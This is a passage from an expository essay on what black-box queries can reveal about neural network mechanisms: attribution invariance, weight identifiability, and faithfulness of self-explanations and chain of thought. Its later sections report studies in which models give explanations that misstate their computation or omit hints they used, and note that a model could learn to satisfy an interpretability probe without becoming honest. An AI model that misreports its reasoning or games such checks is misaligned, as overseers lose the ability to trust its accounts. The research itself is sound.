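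The investigator chooses the first query before seeing any output, so it is the same for both networks, and both return the same score. The second query can depend only on that score, so it is also the same, and by the same reasoning so is every later query. After any number of queries, the investigator has the same record for both networks and reaches the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.

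Guessing at random doesn't help. If the investigator answers "A" with probability p when A is running, they also answer "A" with probability p when B is running. Their chance of being right is p when A is running and 1 − p when B is running, which averages to one half for any p.

The proof requires the networks' outputs to agree exactly, but computers round their results. Suppose the scorer rounds every intermediate result to three significant digits. On (3, −1000), Network A computes h = 1003, rounds it to 1000 and outputs 1000 − 1000 = 0. Network B also rounds h1 to 1000, but adds it to −997 and outputs half of 3, which is 1.5. The correct score is 3, but the two outputs differ, so one query is enough to distinguish the networks.

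Other pairs of networks give identical outputs even with rounding. For example, we could replace Network A's hidden unit with two copies of it, each with half the outgoing weight. Halving a number is normally exact on a binary computer, so the outputs match to the last digit. The mechanisms still differ, because zeroing one hidden unit on (3, 1) lowers the score to 1 in the original and to 2 in the version with copies.

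### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues call an attribution method implementation invariant if it always gives functionally equivalent networks the same scores. They think every attribution method should have this property, because attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, which doesn't involve the steps in between.

The function alone determines the scores of any invariant method. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and LIME are invariant because they use only outputs. Gradients are invariant because a function has the same slope however a network computes it, and integrated gradients are invariant for the same reason. When inputs are numerical, queries are enough to estimate both, so access to the internals is convenient but not necessary.

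Some white-box methods are not invariant. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass the output score back through the network one unit at a time, using a discrete slope instead of a gradient. In DeepLIFT, this slope is the change in a unit's output between the baseline and the input, divided by the change in the unit's own input. This avoids a weakness of plain gradients, which are zero if a function is flat at the input, even if it rose between the baseline and the input.

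The counterexample uses two equivalent networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Both networks return 0 on the baseline (0, 0) and 1 on the input (3, 1). In f, the quantity inside the outer rectifier rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises by 1, so the discrete slope is 1/2. Since x1 raises that quantity by 3 and x2 lowers it by 1, their DeepLIFT scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the same quantity rises from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1. The inner rectifier cuts the contribution of x1 from 3 to 2, so the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

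The scores differ because g loses part of the rise before the two inputs are combined, which lowers the score of x1 alone, while f loses it afterwards, so the inputs share the loss. Sundararajan and colleagues say this happens because the chain rule, which multiplies the slopes of successive steps, fails for discrete slopes. The rule does hold for the formula they print, which describes a single chain of steps, because the differences cancel. But their example shows that the rule can fail where inputs are combined.

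DeepLIFT happens to give networks A and B the same scores, 3 and 0, for the input (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). Testing a method on one pair of equivalent networks therefore cannot show that it is invariant.

Attention scores have the same problem. Jain and Wallace found in a 2019 study that quite different attention patterns often yield the same prediction, according to the course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 7*.

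Even Token Highlighter is not invariant when the input is text, because its scores are the lengths of gradients with respect to embeddings, and embeddings are part of the implementation. Suppose two tokens have gradients of (3, 4) and (0, 4.5), with lengths of 5 and 4.5. Suppose we then multiply the first number in every embedding by 3 and have the next layer divide it by 3. The model still responds to every prompt as before, but the gradients are now (1, 4) and (0, 4.5), with lengths of about 4.1 and 4.5, so the ranking is reversed. Gradient times input would not change, because the first number in each embedding is multiplied by 3 and the first number in its gradient is divided by 3.

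Attribution can be black-box, but no number of queries is enough for some attribution methods. A defender of DeepLIFT could reply that they want to know how this particular network handled x1, which is reasonable but partly a mechanistic question.

Invariance is also easy to satisfy, since a method that gives every input a score of 1 is invariant. A useful method must also give different scores when the function changes in a relevant way. According to the notes from Bau Lab, guided backpropagation, a method for images, produced similar pictures for trained networks and for networks with random weights.

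### What queries leave uncertain

Leave-one-out scores depend on the model's outputs for only a few inputs. An investigator who can query the model on all of them gets exact scores, as long as the output is a number that doesn't vary between runs. Anyone can check a contrastive prompt just as reliably by reading the new response.

Claims that something doesn't exist, such as the claim that no smaller edit would have worked, are much harder to support. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. If someone altered the scorer to reject (2.71, 2.71) and nothing else, millions of queries might not reveal the change.

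An attribution score also depends on whether it is computed from the model's probabilities or only from its text. Suppose deleting a sentence lowers the probability of the answer "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6, and the service always returns the likeliest word. The text is "yes" both times, so a score based only on the text is zero. More queries would not reveal the drop, because two models can return the same text for every prompt while their probabilities differ. If the service instead picks words at random according to their probabilities, repeated runs would reveal it.

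Queries can therefore produce only scores that can be computed from the kind of output they return. The first half of the argument holds in principle for each kind of output, but in practice many of the scores are estimates.

A commercial service may also put filters around its model, and Casper and colleagues note that black-box access doesn't let an auditor study the filters separately from the model. If deleting a sentence from the prompt turns a refusal into an answer, the sentence may have triggered a filter rather than affected the model. The attribution is still correct for the service as a whole.

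### What behaviour can rule out

Queries can rule out some mechanisms, even though they can't single out one. The scorer returns 0 for (0, 0), 3 for (3, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). A network with no hidden units can only add up weighted inputs and a constant, so it would have to return 4 for (3, 1). The scorer returns 3, so these four queries rule out every such network.

Experimental psychologists similarly use people's errors and reaction times to reject theories of how the mind does a task. The theories they can't reject may still differ greatly.

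Queries can rule out some explanations of how a language model does arithmetic without settling which one is right. If a model correctly adds numbers that it never saw together in training, it can't just be looking up memorised sums. But *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites some studies in which models seem to use a collection of heuristics and others that found more orderly, digit-by-digit procedures. It concludes that there is no unified account yet, even though the researchers in those studies could look inside the models.

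A transformer (the type of network behind current language models) in *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) had to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The digit that multiplies B^D is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 57, B = 4 and D = 1, the formula divides 57 by 4, rounds down to 14, and takes the remainder of 14 divided by 4, which is 2. The transformer was almost perfect on combinations of number and base that it had not seen, and its activations represented quantities from the formula. However, the route to the output that the researchers identified did not carry those quantities. Other routes might, but neither the model's accuracy nor the presence of the quantities in its activations was enough to show that it used them to compute its answer.

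### Recovering weights from outputs

The strongest challenge to the argument is that, under some conditions, a network's function determines its weights, except for changes that make no real difference. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* traces these results to the 1990s, when researchers proved them for smooth activation functions such as tanh. It also cites later work that reconstructs the weights of ReLU networks from queries.

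Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, study ReLU networks with a fixed architecture (the number of layers and of units in each). They call a set of weights identifiable if every other set that computes the same function differs from it only by reordering units within a layer or rescaling them. They prove that identifiable weights exist for every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. Small changes to these weights leave them identifiable.

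"Most" in the title refers to architectures. The theorem doesn't imply that most networks of a given architecture are identifiable, and identifiability can fail in simple ways. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) gives the example of a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, so its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output.

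Preferring the smallest network doesn't always settle which implementation is running. Grillo and Montúfar also construct networks in which no unit can be removed but the weights can still vary continuously without changing the function.

Network A is not identifiable either. Its mirror image computes ReLU(x2 − x1) and adds x1, which also outputs the larger input. The two networks have the same architecture, but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. On (3, 1), the hidden unit's value is 2 in Network A and 0 in its mirror image. Someone who knew the exact architecture and the score for every input still could not tell whether the hidden unit was active on that input.

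When queries do recover a network's weights up to reordering and rescaling of its units, they are enough for a mechanistic study too, because those changes don't affect what each unit does or how the units are connected. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give conditions under which the outputs on only part of the input space are enough for this recovery. They point out that recovery assures users that they can interpret the internal features, but also makes attacks easier and could expose sensitive training data.

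The argument still holds because it concerns queries alone, whereas recovery also requires knowing the architecture and assuming that the weights are of a suitable kind. The recovery results also mostly concern plain networks with exact numerical outputs. Grillo and Montúfar mention that researchers have only started to classify the corresponding symmetries of transformers, and sampled text reveals far less than exact numbers do. Recovery matters for small numerical models such as the scorer, but it gives little reason to expect that an investigator could work out a large language model's mechanism from its replies. Even with the weights, several mechanistic descriptions can pass the standard tests.

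### Inferring a mechanism from a stand-in

A researcher who can't see inside a closed model may study an open one that behaves similarly. Finding a mechanism in the open model doesn't show that the closed one uses it, because even models that behave identically can have different mechanisms.

Queries provide stronger evidence for a mechanism if it predicts something that other mechanisms don't. The circuit for "Mary" and "John", for example, predicted that an extra mention of "Mary" would lead GPT-2 small to choose the wrong name. Suppose half of the models that can do some task use a certain mechanism, and 90% of those make an unusual mistake that only 30% of the others make. Seeing the closed model make the mistake raises the probability that it uses the mechanism from 50% to 75%. Confirming a second, independent prediction with the same rates would raise it to 90%.

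These figures are invented, and the initial 50% is the hardest to obtain in practice. Researchers can estimate it only by examining the internals of many models and checking how often the mechanism occurs. The closed model's developer could provide much better evidence by running the relevant patching experiment and publishing the result.

### Asking the model

Language models can answer questions about themselves. If a model could describe how it reached an answer, a customer could get a mechanistic explanation from a text query alone.

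The proof also applies to asking a model to explain itself. Two language models with the same input-output function but different mechanisms would give the same reply to "How did you reach that answer?", because the reply is itself an output. If the reply is specific enough to distinguish the mechanisms, it is false for at least one of the models. A model's account of itself could still be true, but the text alone can't show that. Evidence that a model's accounts are reliable has to come from comparing them with its internals.

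Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, made such comparisons part of the training. They kept a target model fixed and trained a second model, the explainer, to answer three types of question about it:

- What kind of text activates a given internal feature?
- How would the output change if we patched in an activation from another prompt?
- How would the output change without a certain part of the prompt?

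The correct answers came from running interpretability methods on the target. For patching, a prompt might be "Paris is the capital of", with activations patched in from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and to what. For the third question, each prompt was a multiple-choice question followed by a hint such as "Hint: A".

In the main condition, the explainer started as a copy of the target. The researchers compared it with explainers made from other models to see whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself. The first row of the table shows another language model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how closely the descriptions matched reference descriptions. The other rows show the percentage of predictions that were exactly correct.

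| Question | Target | Trained copy of the target | Trained different model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature descriptions | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.0 |
| Removing the hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.9 |

Training made the largest difference. Untrained Qwen3-8B predicted that the hint would matter in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen prompts so that it mattered in about half. Models also did better when they were copies of the target, and larger size didn't make up for not being a copy. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored between 63.9 and 74.1 on feature descriptions, depending on how the researchers connected it to the smaller model's activations.

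An explainer made from Llama-3-8B, the target's predecessor, had about the same advantage as the copy, scoring 77.0 on feature descriptions. This suggests that closely related models represent information in similar ways, which is relevant to stand-ins. It is only indirect evidence, since describing a feature is not the same as sharing a mechanism.

The explainer did not produce mechanistic explanations from queries alone. For feature descriptions and patching, both the training signal and the questions came from the target's internals, because the researchers inserted the relevant activations into the explainer's input. Only the questions about hints used text alone, and they concern the input-output function. The explainer also predicted the effect of single interventions rather than describing a whole computation. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations with more rigorous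 methods when the stakes are high.

### Stated reasoning and actual computation

Most models have had no such training, but many write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that this text is not enough to explain an answer. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation: the steps affect the answer, the answer depends on the stated reasoning rather than on something else, the text omits no critical cause, and the reasoning follows the appropriate standards, such as logic. They grant that the last condition is not strict, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

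Lindsey and colleagues' clearest case of a mismatch between a model's explanation and its computation is the sum 36 + 59, which they traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some features in the model worked like a lookup table, for instance for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and others calculated. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. The model gave this account after answering, so the case doesn't show that a chain of thought written before the answer would be equally wrong.

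A chain of thought differs from an account given afterward because each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next word. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, concludes that models use the written steps as an external memory, but also run several processes in parallel and take shortcuts. The text can therefore be part of the computation and still describe it incompletely.

Queries can partly test whether a model's written steps explain its answer. If a service lets users edit the steps and have the model continue, they can see whether the answer changes, which amounts to input attribution for the chain of thought. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers cut chains short or put errors into them and the answer often stayed the same. Such a test can show that an answer didn't depend on the written steps,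 but not what computation produced it. The paper also cites an earlier argument that people treat text trained to accompany a process as a report on that process, although nothing in the training justifies this.

In another test, a 2025 study cited by Barez and colleagues, researchers added a suggested answer to the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also note other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate the problem.

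Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, compared stated reasoning with signs of the computation inside three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect something in a model's activations. There were three tasks:

- In two-step factual questions, such as who the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse is, they checked whether the text and the activations both contained the intermediate answer, Justin Bieber.
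- In questions with a misleading hint, they checked whether the model had used the hint and whether it acknowledged this.
- In two-digit multiplication, they checked whether the written intermediate results added up to the final answer and whether the model had really obtained the answer by adding them.

The table gives the range across the three models.

| Task | In the text only | Inside the model only | Agreement score |
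|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 32.0–54.3% | 0.0–17.5% | 0.448–0.511 |
| Misleading hints | 2.0–9.0% | 10.1–29.9% | 0.574–0.595 |
| Multiplication | 7.9–23.6% | 6.0–26.2% | 0.587–0.759 |

The agreement score is a macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to cases where the probe detects the strategy and cases where it doesn't, however rare either is. It can therefore differ from the share of cases that agree. Qwen3-8B's text and activations agreed in 80.9% of the hint cases, but its score was only 0.586, because the model seldom used the hint and its text often omitted the hint when it did.

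The direction of the mismatch depended on the task. On the two-step questions, the models often named an intermediate answer that the probe did not find inside them, which suggests they took a shortcut to the final answer. When given hints, the models more often left out something they had used. Llama and Gemma acknowledged the hint in only 23 to 29% of the cases where it had driven the answer.

Some of the mismatches are probably probe errors, since the probes were between 83% and 91% accurate on new examples. These errors matter most for the two-step questions, where a probe that detects nothing may have missed something. But error rates this low are unlikely to explain the mismatches in about half of Gemma's answers.

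Hong and colleagues then rewarded the models for agreement between the text and the probes, and the best method in each setting raised the agreement score by a quarter on average. In multiplication, the models began to compute the answer by following their written steps, but in the other two tasks they changed only what they reported. A model rewarded this way might learn to satisfy the probe instead of becoming more honest, but the gains also appeared with other interpretability methods.

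*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks the J-space, the part of a model's activations associated with words it is likely to write, alongside the visible chain of thought. In its examples, the J-space and the chain of thought developed more similarly when the reasoning was faithful, especially near the end. Like the probes, this method requires access to the model's internals.

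The most favourable evidence for self-explanations concerns behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other language models then predicted the judgement on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

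gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37%. They also raised accuracy more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

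Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor that read them mispredicted the similar case. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This criterion tests what the explanation reveals about the input-output function, so an explanation could meet it perfectly and still describe the wrong mechanism. For example, an observer who was told that the scorer takes the midpoint of its inputs and adds half the distance between them could predict every score correctly, even if the scorer were Network A.
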